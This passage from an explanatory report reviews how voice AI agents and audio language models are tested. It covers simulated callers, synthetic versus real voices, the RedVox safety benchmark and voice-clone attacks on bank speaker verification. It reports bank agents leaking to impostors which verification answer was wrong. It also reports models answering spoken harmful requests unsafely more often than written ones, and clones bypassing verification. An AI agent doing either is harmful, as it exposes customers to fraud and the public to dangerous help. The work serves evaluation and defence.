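The agents were much worse at keeping information from callers who had not passed the check. They succeeded on 11 of 33 calls in which the caller repeatedly failed the check, 13 of 33 in which the caller tried to learn which detail was wrong, and 11 of 33 in which the caller tried to obtain a name or address. An agent that reveals which answer was wrong helps an impostor even if it refuses to replace a card. A single language model judged the calls, and Meyer and colleagues did not compare its verdicts with human judgements, but the gap between the two groups of scenarios is too large for occasional errors to explain.

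The bank's agent could leak these details because it looked up the customer's record and compared the answers itself. In the later energy benchmark, a separate tool compared them and reported only whether they matched, and the account stayed locked until they did. Agents followed the rules on access and disclosure in 99 per cent of those calls. The callers were genuine customers, so the result does not show how the agents would treat an impostor. An agent still cannot reveal a record it has never seen, although it can invent one.

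### When the caller makes the mistake

Simulated callers are language models, and they sometimes depart from their instructions. If a caller hangs up before the agent can make a booking, the database will be wrong even though the agent made no mistake. Ray and colleagues had two people examine 91 failed calls and identify the first serious error in each. The agent made that error in 77 calls and the caller made it in 14.

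Bogavelli and colleagues try to remove such calls before they score the agent. A program first checks that the call ended properly and did not, for example, lose its connection. A language model then reads the conversation and looks for five kinds of mistake by the caller:

- making a request that was not part of its goal
- hanging up too early
- withholding information that the agent needs
- repeating a request that the agent has already carried out
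- departing from the decision tree

Another model checks the audio for names and codes that the synthetic voice mispronounced. If a call fails any of these checks, the software discards it and reruns the scenario.

In tests of four agents, 12 per cent of calls had to be rerun because of errors by the simulated caller. The caller's behaviour caused nearly all of these reruns, and faulty speech caused less than 4 per cent. Among 714 calls that the language model flagged for behaviour, the caller hung up too early in 64 per cent and departed from the decision tree in 53 per cent. Many calls contained more than one mistake.

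Excluding calls for caller errors can also distort a comparison, because the agent may have provoked the error. Meyer and colleagues excluded 305 calls for this reason, and 85 of them involved Vapi. Vapi filled pauses with stock phrases while it worked, and the simulated caller tended to hang up when it heard them, despite instructions to wait. With all exclusions applied, Vapi's completion rate rose from 14.7 to 20.5 per cent, which moved it from last place to eleventh of 14. If real customers would also have hung up, the lower rate is more accurate.

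The checks in *EVA-Bench* verify that a simulated caller followed its instructions, but not that it behaved like a real customer. Seven reviewers listened to 50 of the airline calls and judged the caller realistic in all of them. However, Ray et al. and Bhosale et al. both say that their simulated callers are more patient than real people.

The choice of language model for the caller can change the result considerably. Bhosale and colleagues tested one agent, GPT-Realtime-2.1, with three different caller models, running 45 conversations with each. The agent succeeded in 27 per cent of conversations when the caller was a Gemini model, 38 per cent when it was the OpenAI model used for the main results, and 58 per cent when it was Anthropic's Sonnet 5. In the main results, only nine points separate the three best agents. Rankings would still be meaningful if a change of caller affected every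 agent equally, but the experiment didn't test this because it included only one agent.

Synthetic voices can also distort test results if they are too quiet. Voice agents detect speech with software that ignores sounds below a certain threshold. Bhosale and colleagues found that, at the default threshold, one persona got no response in any of 27 sessions and another succeeded in only 1 of 77 runs. Lowering the threshold largely solved the problem, and the team used the lower setting for its scored conversations after checking that agents could detect every persona. At the default setting, a tester could easily have mistaken a quiet recording for an agent's inability to understand an accent.

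The personas differ in accent, gender and speaking rate, and agents do better with some than with others. Bhosale and colleagues warn that the set represents no real population, and that a gap between two personas is evidence only about those personas, not about the people they resemble. Each scenario also always uses the same persona, so a persona with a low success rate may have had harder tasks.

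## Whether synthetic voices stand in for real speakers

Speaker diversity is the range of accents, ages, genders, emotions and speaking styles in a set of recordings. In practice the term can refer to three different properties, and a set can have one without the others.

A set of test voices can be varied in three ways. The simplest is to include many voices. A thousand recordings of young American newsreaders would meet that standard, but testers would learn little from them about how a system treats anyone else. The second is controlled difference, where two recordings contain the same words and differ in a single trait, such as accent. The third is coverage of a population, where the voices resemble the people who will use the system, in roughly the right proportions. Coverage tends to make control harder, because real callers differ in many ways at once.

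Synthesis provides many voices cheaply, and Aloufi and colleagues chose it because it also gives control. But a tester who wants to predict how a system will treat real people relies on three premises:

- The synthetic voice has the intended trait, such as a Nigerian accent or an angry tone.
- The model reacts to that trait and not to traces of synthesis in the sound.
- The voices span the people who will use the system.

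A test can find real faults even if one of these premises is false. For example, a model that helps plan a fraud is at fault even if the request came from a synthetic voice. The premises matter for conclusions about people, such as how often a model fails callers with a particular accent.

### Whether a synthetic accent sounds right

Companies that sell synthetic voices label them by accent, and testers often have to rely on those labels. In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested the labels of 58 stock voices from two companies, Speechify and ElevenLabs. They played the voices to 250 people whose accent matched the label, and asked which of five accents they heard. The listeners weren't told that the label matched their accent. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the company's label.

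| Label | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98 | 100 |
| British | 90 | 82 |
| Australian | 81 | 0 |
| African | 78 | 10 |
| Indian | 67 | 12 |

Listeners mostly took the mislabelled voices for American or British ones. Anyone who then used ElevenLabs' Australian voices to test how a model treats Australians would have tested how it treats speakers with a different accent. The study used the company's default model from 2024, and newer voices may well be better. The labels are also vague, since all of ElevenLabs' "African" voices were Nigerian.

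Clones of real speakers came closer. Michel and colleagues cloned recordings of people with the same five accents, and listeners rated accent accuracy at 69 per cent for Speechify and 78.5 per cent for ElevenLabs, with little variation between accents. When 26 people heard clones of their own voices, eight said that Speechify had neutralised their accent and five that it had given them the wrong one. ElevenLabs made these mistakes less often, but six people found their accent exaggerated or otherwise artificial.

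Cloned voices can distort a test if cloning neutralises the speakers' accents. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, used three commercial services to clone 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. The 67 listeners judged the clones of accented speakers to be less like the originals than the clones of standard speakers. They also found the clones easier to understand than the real people, and the improvement was larger for accented speakers. If voice systems respond the same way, a test with cloned voices will make them look better at handling accents than they are.

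Software that compares voices would not have alerted the tester, because a clone can lose some of the speaker's accent and still measure as close to the original. Yang and colleagues used five speaker-embedding models to measure the distance between each speaker's voice and its clone. After they allowed for how much each person's own recordings varied, the accented clones were no further from their originals than the standard ones.

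Human listeners can miss errors too, especially in accents they don't know. Yang and colleagues excluded listeners from the accented speakers' region. According to *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (2026), listeners may be unable to tell the best synthetic speech from real recordings when they don't know the speaker, but people distinguish recordings of themselves from synthetic copies with 87 per cent accuracy, mainly by accent and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech).

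However, cloning does not always remove an accent. Cloning models can copy a speaker's accent along with the rest of the voice, so Yang and Hansen (2026) developed a way to neutralise it in *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Accent Analogy Guidance*, worked on the related problem of clones keeping the original recording's accent when they speak a foreign language. A tester therefore cannot assume that a clone has kept or lost the speaker's accent, and has to ask people who know the accent to check.

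### Tone of voice and pronunciation

Emotion and tone are also difficult to synthesise. *MULTIVOX* (Selvakumar, Seth and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 spoken questions about pictures and videos. The right answers depend partly on how the speaker sounds or on background noise, and each question has a counterpart with the same words and picture but a different sound. For example, someone who asks "Am I being too loud?" in a library should be reassured if they ask softly, but not if they ask at normal volume. Professional actors recorded most of the questions, so controlled differences do not strictly require synthesis.

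Ten listeners rated 100 of the actors' recordings and synthetic versions of them, apparently on a five-point scale. For conveying the intended trait, the actors scored 4.6, ElevenLabs 3.1 and CosyVoice, another text-to-speech system, 2.4. For naturalness, they scored 4.5, 3.3 and 2.1. The comparison favoured the actors somewhat, because the team had already revised any recording in which two checkers did not both hear the intended trait. Even so, a tester using these synthetic voices to study how models respond to anger would often have played the models speech that did not sound very angry.

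Synthetic speech works much better when only the words matter. For *S3-Bench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) synthesised science questions full of technical terms and abbreviations, which synthesisers often mispronounce. They worked out the correct pronunciations in advance, transcribed every recording with software, and inspected and remade any that did not match the text. They kept 1,980 of about 2,200 questions, and a manual check found 99 per cent of those kept clear and correctly pronounced.

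That figure describes the set after the team had removed the failures, so it is not the synthesiser's own success rate. It shows that careful testers can get the words right even in difficult material, but not that an accent or a mood comes through, because the check did not cover them.

### Real speakers and their own clones

A synthetic voice may affect a model differently from a human one, even if it has the right accent. The most direct test is to compare recordings of real people with clones of their voices saying the same sentences. Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) did this for speech recognisers in *Synthetic Twins*, using 507 Turkish sentences that volunteers had recorded for Common Voice, a public collection.

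They made several synthetic versions of each recording. One used a stock voice. Another used a clone of the speaker's voice, made from a different recording of what software judged to be the same person. Another added the real recording's background noise and frequency balance, which the team calls its channel, to the clone. Six recognisers then transcribed the real and synthetic recordings. If a synthetic version were a perfect stand-in, a recogniser would make as many errors on it as on the real recordings, and in the same sentences.

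Tuncer and colleagues also calculated how many real recordings would be as good a guide to a recogniser's error rate as each synthetic set. The error rate, *W*, is the share of words the recogniser gets wrong across all the real recordings. Estimates from random samples of *n* real recordings differ from *W* by some average amount. The calculation finds the *n* at which that average equals the difference between the synthetic set's estimate and *W*.

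In the table, agreement is the correlation between errors on the real and synthetic versions of each sentence, where 1 is perfect. The gap is the average difference in word error rate, in percentage points. XTTS, Chatterbox and VoxCPM2 are the synthesisers.

| Version | Agreement | Gap | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS, stock voice | 0.38 | 5.8 | 9 |
| XTTS, clone | 0.44 | 3.6 | 32 |
| XTTS, clone with channel | 0.44 | 5.2 | 19 |
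| Chatterbox, stock voice | 0.41 | 2.7 | 56 |
| Chatterbox, clone | 0.55 | 3.4 | 21 |
| Chatterbox, clone with channel | 0.50 | 1.4 | 122 |
| VoxCPM2, clone | 0.62 | 10.2 | 3 |
| The real recordings | 1 | 0 | 251 |

The 507 real recordings were worth only 251 because the team selected them for the quality of the speaker match, not at random. The best synthetic set was worth about half as much, at 122, but this estimate is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 49 to 239).

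Cloning increased the overlap between the sentences recognisers got wrong with synthetic voices and those they got wrong with the real speakers. The increase was statistically significant for Chatterbox and VoxCPM2. The team repeated the Chatterbox tests on a second collection, where they knew for certain which recordings came from the same person. Agreement rose from 0.31 with a stock voice to 0.50 with clones, and worth rose from 8 to 52. Recognisers' errors therefore depend partly on something in the individual voice that a clone can reproduce.

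A close likeness did not guarantee a good estimate of the error rate. VoxCPM2's clones resembled the speakers most closely, but they were so easy to understand that the recognisers made far fewer errors on them than on the real recordings. As a result, the set was only as useful for this purpose as three real recordings. The direction of the bias also varies. On the second collection, Chatterbox's stock voice was harder to transcribe than the real speakers, so a tester cannot correct the estimate by assuming that synthetic speech is always too easy.

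Some of the mismatch is due to chance in the synthesis. When the team generated one set of clones twice with different random seeds, the two versions agreed at only 0.69, so agreement with real speech could not be expected to be much higher.

On the Common Voice sentences, the six recognisers ranked in the same order with Chatterbox's synthetic voices as with the real recordings, even without cloning. Tuncer and colleagues conclude that synthetic speech can support coarse comparisons but cannot separate systems of similar quality or establish how many errors a system makes.

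### Evidence from children and from maths questions

The largest differences between synthetic and real speech appear with children. Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, cloned the voices of 80 children from recordings of 7- to 12-year-olds telling stories about pictures. They trained Whisper-small, a small speech recogniser, on real or cloned speech and tested it on both. The table gives the percentage of words the recogniser got wrong.

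| Training | Cloned children | Real children |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.7 | 19.8 |
| Real recordings | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Cloned recordings | 2.1 | 16.4 |

After training on cloned speech, the recogniser made almost eight times as many errors on real children's speech as on cloned children's speech. Part of that difference arises because it was trained on the same synthesiser's output. But even without further training, it made more than twice as many errors on real children's speech, so the training doesn't explain the whole difference. In a 2026 study that Tuncer and colleagues cite, Tay and colleagues found almost six times as many errors on real child speech as on synthetic child speech.

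The scripts may be a bigger problem than the voices. Goodarzi and colleagues removed hesitations such as "um", excluded long sentences, and had the synthesiser read out the rest. Real children hesitate and speak less precisely when telling a story, so a clone reading a tidy script leaves out much of what makes them hard to understand, however well it copies their voices.

Evidence on the other side comes from *Hearing is Believing?*, a 2026 study of whether audio language models give in to users who are wrong. As a check, three people recorded the same 100 maths questions that a synthesiser had read. A small audio version of GPT-4o scored 95 with the synthetic voice and 95, 95 and 97 with the three people. Qwen2-Audio scored 47 with the synthetic voice and between 47 and 51 with the people. Its scores matched less closely on another of the study's measures, at 23.5 with the synthetic voice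 and between 25.5 and 36.2 with the people.

Synthetic voices may work well for maths questions because all the information is in the words. The results suggest that a clear synthetic voice is a reasonable substitute for a real speaker when the speaker's identity and manner are irrelevant. They provide little evidence about tests of accent or emotion, and they cover only three speakers and two models, which leaves out most of the variety in real use.

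### RedVox: harmful requests in real voices

Most published safety tests of audio language models use synthetic speech in English. In *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the documentation of 38 speech models and found non-English safety results for only three. They then built RedVox, a set of harmful requests recorded by real people in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish.

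The speakers were 52 researchers from seven institutions, all volunteers. They adapted two existing collections of written prompts, one about crime, weapons, drugs, sexual content and self-harm, and the other about stereotypes. For each prompt, a volunteer read the harmful part aloud and typed a short question to go with it. For instance, a volunteer might say that women are less logical than men and type a question asking whether that could be true.

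The volunteers also wrote out each complete request. The researchers paired this text with six seconds of silence, background noise or the babble of many voices to test whether the mere presence of audio makes a model less safe.

Eight models answered the requests, and GPT-5.5 classified each answer as safe, unsafe, controversial (neither fully harmless nor clearly harmful), or safe by accident (harmless only because the model had misunderstood). OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest share of unsafe answers, at 1.1 per cent, and Mistral's Voxtral had the highest, at 21.9 per cent. Another 9.9 per cent of GPT-realtime-2's answers were safe only by accident, so its low unsafe share is partly due to poor comprehension.

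Across all eight models, 5.1 per cent of answers were unsafe in English and 10.0 per cent in the other languages. These figures cover every kind of input, and only about a quarter of the items contain speech, so they mostly reflect written requests accompanied by silence or noise. After accounting for differences between requests and speakers, the odds of an unsafe or controversial answer were significantly higher in Spanish, Italian and French than in English. They were also higher in German, but not significantly. In Italian, Spanish and German, the safety gap with English was larger for spoken requests than for text alone.

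Speech also produced more harmful answers than text. Depending on the model, between 10 and 44 per cent of answers to spoken requests were unsafe or controversial. The estimated odds of such an answer were about 2.6 times as high for speech as for text alone.

A difference in format makes that comparison hard to interpret. In the spoken version, the model receives the harmful statement as audio and the question as text and has to combine them, whereas in the text version it receives the whole request in one piece. Splitting the request might weaken a model's safeguards even if both parts were in writing. Savoldi and colleagues chose the split because models often misunderstand instructions given only as audio, and they acknowledge that it adds a variable. A written version split in the same way would help separate the effect of the voice from that of the format.

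The silent recordings give a cleaner comparison because the wording is identical with and without them. Adding silence raised the odds of an unsafe or controversial answer by roughly three-quarters, so some of the extra risk in audio occurs without any voice, real or synthetic.

RedVox has no synthetic versions of its recordings, so it does not allow a direct comparison between real and synthetic voices. Its results do agree with the synthetic tests that models can be less safe with speech than with text. Phi-4 and Qwen2-Audio, which Aloufi and colleagues found less safe with a synthetic voice than with text, belong to the group of open-weight models that generally gave more harmful answers to speech in RedVox.

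### Weak effects of real accents

The agreement is less clear for accents. Five native and 13 non-native speakers contributed to the English part of RedVox, and Savoldi and colleagues compared the eight models' answers to the two groups. Any disadvantage for non-native speakers was negligible or not statistically significant in five models, small in Gemma 4 and Voxtral, and moderate in GPT-realtime-2. GPT-realtime-2 mainly differed in giving non-native speakers more answers that were safe by accident, which suggests that it understood them less well.

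Savoldi and colleagues contrast this with the work of Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who in 2025 reported strong effects of accent using synthesised voices. One possible explanation is that synthetic accents are unlike real ones. Some of the people Michel and colleagues interviewed thought their cloned accents were exaggerated, and one said a voice assistant's only Indian accent sometimes felt like mockery. Flaws in the synthesis may also be worse for some accents than for others.

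However, the two studies differ in other ways that could explain the contrast. Roh and colleagues studied jailbreaking (deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards), while RedVox uses plain requests. RedVox also groups all non-native speakers together, so strong effects of particular accents could cancel out or disappear in the average. Its non-native speakers were proficient in English and typed part of every request, so their accents had less chance to affect the answer. It also had only five native speakers.

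The contrast is therefore a reason to doubt large accent effects found only with synthetic voices, but it does not disprove them. Cloning the RedVox speakers and repeating the test would be far more informative, because the speakers, requests and models would all stay the same. Lebryk and colleagues did something similar for speech recognisers in 2026. According to Tuncer and colleagues, that study found that clones of real speakers gave results closer to the originals' than generic voices did.

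### Which people the voices represent

A test that uses real recordings can still leave out some of the people who will use a system. In RedVox, nine of the ten German speakers were men, and the published Spanish and French parts have three voices each. All the speakers work in research, and all five languages are European ones that current models handle well. The results are therefore not a reliable estimate for the general public in the countries where those languages are spoken.

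Synthesis can easily supply more voices, but these do not necessarily improve coverage, and Bhosale and colleagues warn that their synthetic personas represent no real population. To measure how much additional voices help when training a recogniser, Goodarzi and colleagues divided 16,000 synthetic recordings among the cloned voices of 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 children. On other children from the same collection, the error rate was 17.4 per cent with five voices and 17.0 per cent with 80. On children from a different collection, it fell from 22.6 per cent with five voices to 20.8 per cent with 40, and 80 brought no further improvement. These results concern training, not testing, but they suggest that the number of voices should not be treated as a measure of diversity.

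Testers can get closer to a real population by sampling voices from a large collection, as Liu and colleagues did with Common Voice for their science questions. This still leaves out people who do not volunteer recordings. Liu and colleagues, like many teams, also discarded samples that scored poorly on an automatic measure of sound quality, and some such measures penalise foreign accents.

Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this bias in *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, using recordings of real people speaking English. UTMOS, a widely used program that predicts how natural listeners will find a recording, gave lower scores to Japanese speakers with stronger accents. Native English listeners also rated Japanese speakers as less natural, at 2.75 out of 5 compared with 4.28 for American speakers.

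The wording of the question made some difference. When Onda and colleagues asked other listeners how human the speech sounded, the ratings were 3.95 and 2.89. Researchers also use scores like those from UTMOS to choose training recordings for synthesisers. Strong accents may therefore unintentionally disappear from both the voices a synthesiser can produce and the samples a tester keeps.

Human listeners with the relevant accent can catch some of these omissions. Several of the people Michel and colleagues interviewed said they had never heard a synthetic voice with their accent. A test using only existing stock voices would have left out those people's accents, no matter how many voices it sampled.

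### The burden on human volunteers

The strongest reason to accept these shortcomings is that recording harmful requests is unpleasant for people and may put them at risk. Of the RedVox volunteers who answered a questionnaire afterwards, 61.5 per cent said they were uncomfortable or very uncomfortable releasing recordings of themselves saying harmful things. They were much more comfortable releasing the same kind of material in writing. The reported percentages imply that 39 of the 52 volunteers responded.

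When asked whether saying a harmful request aloud made them feel more responsible for it than writing it, 56.4 per cent of participants said yes and 23.1 per cent said probably. When asked whether they worried that someone might recognise their voice, 43.6 per cent said yes and 17.9 per cent said probably. Some also mentioned the difficulty of finding a private place to record.

Only half of the volunteers agreed to let the team publish their recordings, which reduced the set from 6,118 items to 3,414 and from 52 voices to 26. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but the loss of speakers made it harder to study differences between native and non-native English. The volunteers were unpaid researchers who understood the purpose of the work, could skip any prompt and could withdraw their consent. People without that background might well be more reluctant, which would make a representative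 set of real voices even harder to collect.

The argument for using synthetic voices is stronger for children. Selvakumar and colleagues cited ethical concerns when they used synthetic speech for the children's voices in their otherwise human recordings. But the evidence that synthetic voices can stand in for real speakers is weakest for children, so tests of children's voices, which most need synthetic speech, are probably among the least accurate.

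Cloning does not remove the problem for adults either. Volunteers don't have to ask for help with a crime themselves if their cloned voices do it, but people may still recognise them in the recordings. Tuncer and colleagues release their clones only on request, even though the sentences come from a public collection. Synthetic voices that don't imitate a real person would protect people better, but they would lack the resemblance to a particular speaker that improved the recognition tests.

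Savoldi and colleagues suggest keeping the real recordings private and having developers submit their models for testing. This would have let them use all 52 voices without publishing any, but they lacked the long-term funding to run such a service. For speech recognition, Tuncer and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of real recordings and using it to choose and check a larger synthetic set. For safety tests, volunteers could record harmless sentences for the real set. This would show whether a model understands the synthetic voices as well as the real ones, but not whether it refuses harmful requests equally often in both.

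## The voice as proof of identity

Some banks let customers prove who they are by speaking on the telephone. Speaker verification software checks whether the caller's voice matches the one on record for the account holder. This is convenient because customers don't have to remember a password, but it also exposes their accounts to voice cloning, since a clone imitates the characteristics the software checks.

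### Voiceprints, scores and thresholds

A voice check begins with enrolment. AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*, the manual for a service that Amazon sold to call centres, describes a typical procedure. On a customer's first call, staff confirmed their identity by other means, such as a code sent by text message. The software then collected 30 seconds of the customer's speech, excluding silence, and computed a voiceprint from it. In current systems, a voiceprint is usually a speaker embedding, a list of numbers of a kind that some cloning systems also use.

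When the customer called again, the software needed about ten seconds of speech to compute a new voiceprint, which it compared with the one stored for that customer. It only had to determine whether two recordings came from the same person, not identify the caller among all the company's customers.

Amazon's software listened to ordinary conversation, while other systems ask for a set phrase. Halifax, a British bank, has customers enrol by repeating "My voice is my password" several times. According to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025), a set phrase leaves a system open to someone who plays back a recording of the customer saying it. It also offers no protection against text-to-speech cloning, which can produce any sentence in the customer's voice.

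The comparison produces a similarity score. Many systems use cosine similarity, which treats each voiceprint as an arrow and measures how closely the two arrows point in the same direction. For an enrolled voiceprint *a* and a new one *b*:

score = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The score is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The system accepts the caller if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Products may convert the score to another scale. Amazon's customers set the threshold as a whole number from 0 to 100, according to AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration*.

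No threshold is right for every call, because a person's voice can sound different with a cold or on another telephone, and two people can sound alike. Raising the threshold makes the system less likely to accept someone else's voice (a false match) but more likely to reject the right person (a false non-match).

Most operators care more about false matches, because a customer who is wrongly rejected can try again or use another method. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reflects this priority. It requires biometric systems, which recognise people by bodily or behavioural traits, to accept no more than 1 in 10,000 impostors. It recommends a false non-match rate below 5 per cent, or 500 in 10,000.

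### Impostors who make no effort

A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 does not measure how well a system resists cloned voices. Testers calculate the rate by comparing recordings of different people speaking in their own voices. Temoshok and colleagues specify this kind of test, which specialists call a zero-effort impostor attempt. Similarly, trying strangers' keys in a front door would not show whether a copy of the owner's key would fit.

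The bypass rate is the share of cloned recordings that the system accepts as the target person. At any given threshold, the three rates come from three different sets of recordings:

- The false match rate is the share of other people's ordinary recordings that score at or above the threshold.
- The false non-match rate is the share of the right person's recordings that score below it.
- The bypass rate is the share of clones that score at or above it.

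A system with a low false match rate can still have a high bypass rate. It could reject all of 10,000 ordinary impostors and still accept every clone. Raising the threshold will usually stop some clones, but how many depends on the quality of the cloning, so testers have to measure the effect with actual clones.

Clones can also be expected to score well on speaker verification because cloning systems like the one Jia and colleagues built in 2018 rely on a network trained to tell speakers apart. These systems are therefore designed to reproduce the kind of features that verification checks.

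### How many clones a verification system accepted

Hong and colleagues trained a verification network of a widely used design on more than a million speech recordings. They set its threshold to accept 1 in 10,000 ordinary impostors, a very low false match rate, and then measured bypass rates.

The targets were the 50 Mandarin speakers described earlier, 25 men and 25 women. Each of the three cloning systems was trained on 20 minutes of a person's speech and then generated another 20 minutes in that person's voice. The table gives the share of cloned recordings that the verification system accepted and their average similarity to the target's voice.

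| Cloning system | Bypass rate (%) | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Voice conversion | 43.1 | 0.558 |
| Text-to-speech, first system | 56.2 | 0.598 |
| Text-to-speech, second system | 82.7 | 0.679 |

The system would be expected to accept one out of 10,000 ordinary impostors. At the same threshold, it would accept about 4,310 out of 10,000 recordings from the least successful cloning system and about 8,270 out of 10,000 from the most successful.

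A stricter threshold would help keep out clones, but it would also reject more genuine customers. Hong and colleagues note that two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. The second text-to-speech system's clones averaged 0.679, which is inside that range. A threshold of 0.7 would probably stop many of them, but it would also reject every genuine caller who scored between 0.6 and 0.7. Hong and colleagues do not report a false non-match rate, so their figures do not show how many customers a stricter setting would turn away.

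The paper is less informative about the products banks use. Hong and colleagues state in the abstract that clones can easily bypass "commercial speaker verification systems", and they mention commercial platforms in the introduction, but the only verification model they describe is one they trained themselves. A commercial product might do better or worse, so the bypass rates should not be read as any bank's failure rate.

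A product might do better partly because it can include a spoofing detector, which classifies speech as human or synthetic. Hong and colleagues tested such detectors separately, so the study's bypass rates are for verification alone. However, a company might not use a detector that is available to it. Amazon's service could estimate the risk that a voice was fake, but it did not return this score to companies that had switched on only speaker authentication.

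Hong and colleagues do not report playing the clones to the verification system over a telephone line, which could change the scores of both clones and customers. They argue that enough speech to train a clone is readily available from social media, podcasts and public speeches. That is true of broadcasters and politicians, but many bank customers have never published 20 minutes of speech. The experiment did not include newer systems that can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech, which would put far more people at risk.

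A bypass rate is an average over recordings, so it does not show how many of the 50 people were easy to impersonate. The risk to an account also depends on how many attempts the bank allows. Temoshok and colleagues let a biometric system without spoofing detection allow five failed attempts in a row before it must impose a delay. If every recording had an independent 43.1 per cent chance of success, at least one of five would succeed about 94 per cent of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because a clone that fails once is more likely to fail again.

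### Tests on real accounts

When Lloyds Banking Group introduced its Voice ID service in 2018, the bank's managing director of telephone banking said it was safer than passwords. An executive at Nuance, the supplier, called voice biometrics more effective than PINs and passwords. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, Lloyds had run a pilot with over 50,000 customers to check that the service would work for a diverse customer base. Such a pilot can show how often the software rejects genuine customers, but not how it responds to a cloned voice.

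In 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his voice to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank. He could see his balances and recent transactions, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. The Wall Street Journal also reported getting past a bank's voice check in 2023, according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* (July 2025).

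The same year, researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada reported attacks on voice authentication that succeeded up to 99 per cent of the time within six attempts against the less sophisticated systems they tested.

The journalists' tests proved that a cloned voice could give access to a real account, which a laboratory experiment cannot prove. A single success, however, does not show how often clones of other customers' voices would work. Hong and colleagues report success rates, but not for a bank's system. Banks could provide rates for their own systems, but Kamel and colleagues found that banks rarely publish their internal audit results.

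### The ban in US government systems

NIST Special Publication 800-63B-4 (Temoshok et al., July 2025) states that "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used", with the capitals marking a binding requirement. The guideline covers how people prove their identity when they use US government systems over a network.

They give several reasons for restricting biometrics in general. The false match rate does not account for deliberate impersonation, so a biometric match cannot provide enough confidence by itself. Biometric traits are not secrets, because other people can often obtain them without consent. A customer can replace a stolen password, but methods for revoking a compromised biometric are not widely available. A biometric comparison yields only a probability, whereas a password is either right or wrong. Storing biometric data centrally also creates privacy risks.

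These objections also apply to faces and fingerprints, but the guideline permits those under certain conditions. A person must also have a physical authenticator, such as a security key, and must always be offered an alternative that does not use biometrics. Face recognition must include software to detect fakes, and fingerprint and iris systems should include it.

The ban on voice appears among these rules about fakes, without its own explanation. Temoshok and colleagues may have thought that fake voices could not be detected reliably enough, but they do not say this.

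The guideline also recommends that a biometric system accept fewer than 7 per cent of impostor attacks in tests. In the experiment by Hong and colleagues, even the least successful cloning system had a bypass rate six times as high. The comparison is not quite fair, because a complete system could also use a spoofing detector, but to meet the guideline that detector would have to stop most of the clones that got through.

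The ban does not cover national security systems, and organisations outside government can choose whether to follow the guideline. An American bank can therefore keep its voice check. A bank that did follow the guideline would have to give up voice comparison even as one check among several, which is the role most defenders of voice comparison now propose for it.

### Whether voice is still useful

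The best-known criticism of voice checks came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) records his conversation there on 22 July 2025 with Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint authentication and that he was terrified some financial institutions still accepted it.

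The experiment by Hong and colleagues supports Altman's practical point, since no bank should rely entirely on a check that accepts 43 per cent of clones. "Fully defeated" overstates their results, because the verification system rejected more than half of the clones from one cloning system and about a sixth of those from the best one.

Companies that sell voice checks also say that matching a voice is not enough. Daon, which sells caller authentication, writes that voice matching without protection against spoofing "cannot confirm the voice on the line is human". ValidSoft, another supplier, says voice biometrics works only if every part of the system is well made, including the detection of fakes. Both sell this protection, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the need for it.

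Bankers and analysts also argue for combining checks. Jim Mortensen, an adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, told American Banker that people had long known that voice ID could be fooled. He recommended combining voice with a PIN or security question, and with software that detects fakes and analyses how customers type or swipe. Adam Gill of Stearns Bank argued for keeping biometrics and adding other checks. His bank combines biometric identification at login with other factors and with warning signs such as a change of device.

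The remaining disagreement is therefore about how much a voice check adds to other checks. Suppose a thief has stolen a customer's PIN, and the bank requires both the PIN and a matching voice. With a system like the one Hong and colleagues tested, a thief speaking normally would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through, compared with between 43 and 83 per cent for a thief using a clone. The voice check would stop nearly all thieves who do not use cloning and some who do.

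The benefit of requiring a matching voice as well as a PIN disappears if the bank accepts the voice instead of the PIN. A thief with a good clone of the customer's voice would then not need to steal anything else, and the customer might have been safer without the voice check. Whether a bank requires voice as an additional proof or accepts it as a substitute can therefore matter more than the accuracy of the software.

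Outsiders often cannot tell which arrangement a bank uses. Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* page says customers who set up the service "won't need to remember extra security information", which suggests that voice replaces at least some other checks. But *DRN 6253088*, a decision by Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service on a complaint against Halifax, describes voice recognition as one of several measures against impersonation. The ombudsman also considered it reasonable for a bank not to discuss its security systems with customers. This secrecy may make fraud harder, but it also prevents customers from judging how much of their security depends on their voice.

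Even a bank that requires several proofs needs a procedure for customers whose voices fail the check. Kamel and colleagues point out that illness, stress, background noise and poor connections can cause false rejections. Banks then usually fall back on PINs, security questions or a conversation with staff, which brings back the weaknesses that voice checks were meant to remove. An impostor whom the software rejects may be able to try these other checks too.

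These rejections could be frequent. Bank of Ireland's voice identification handles about 11,000 calls a day, according to industry press that Kamel and colleagues cite. At a hypothetical false rejection rate of 5 per cent, the limit that Temoshok and colleagues recommend, the bank would have to identify 550 genuine customers a day in some other way.

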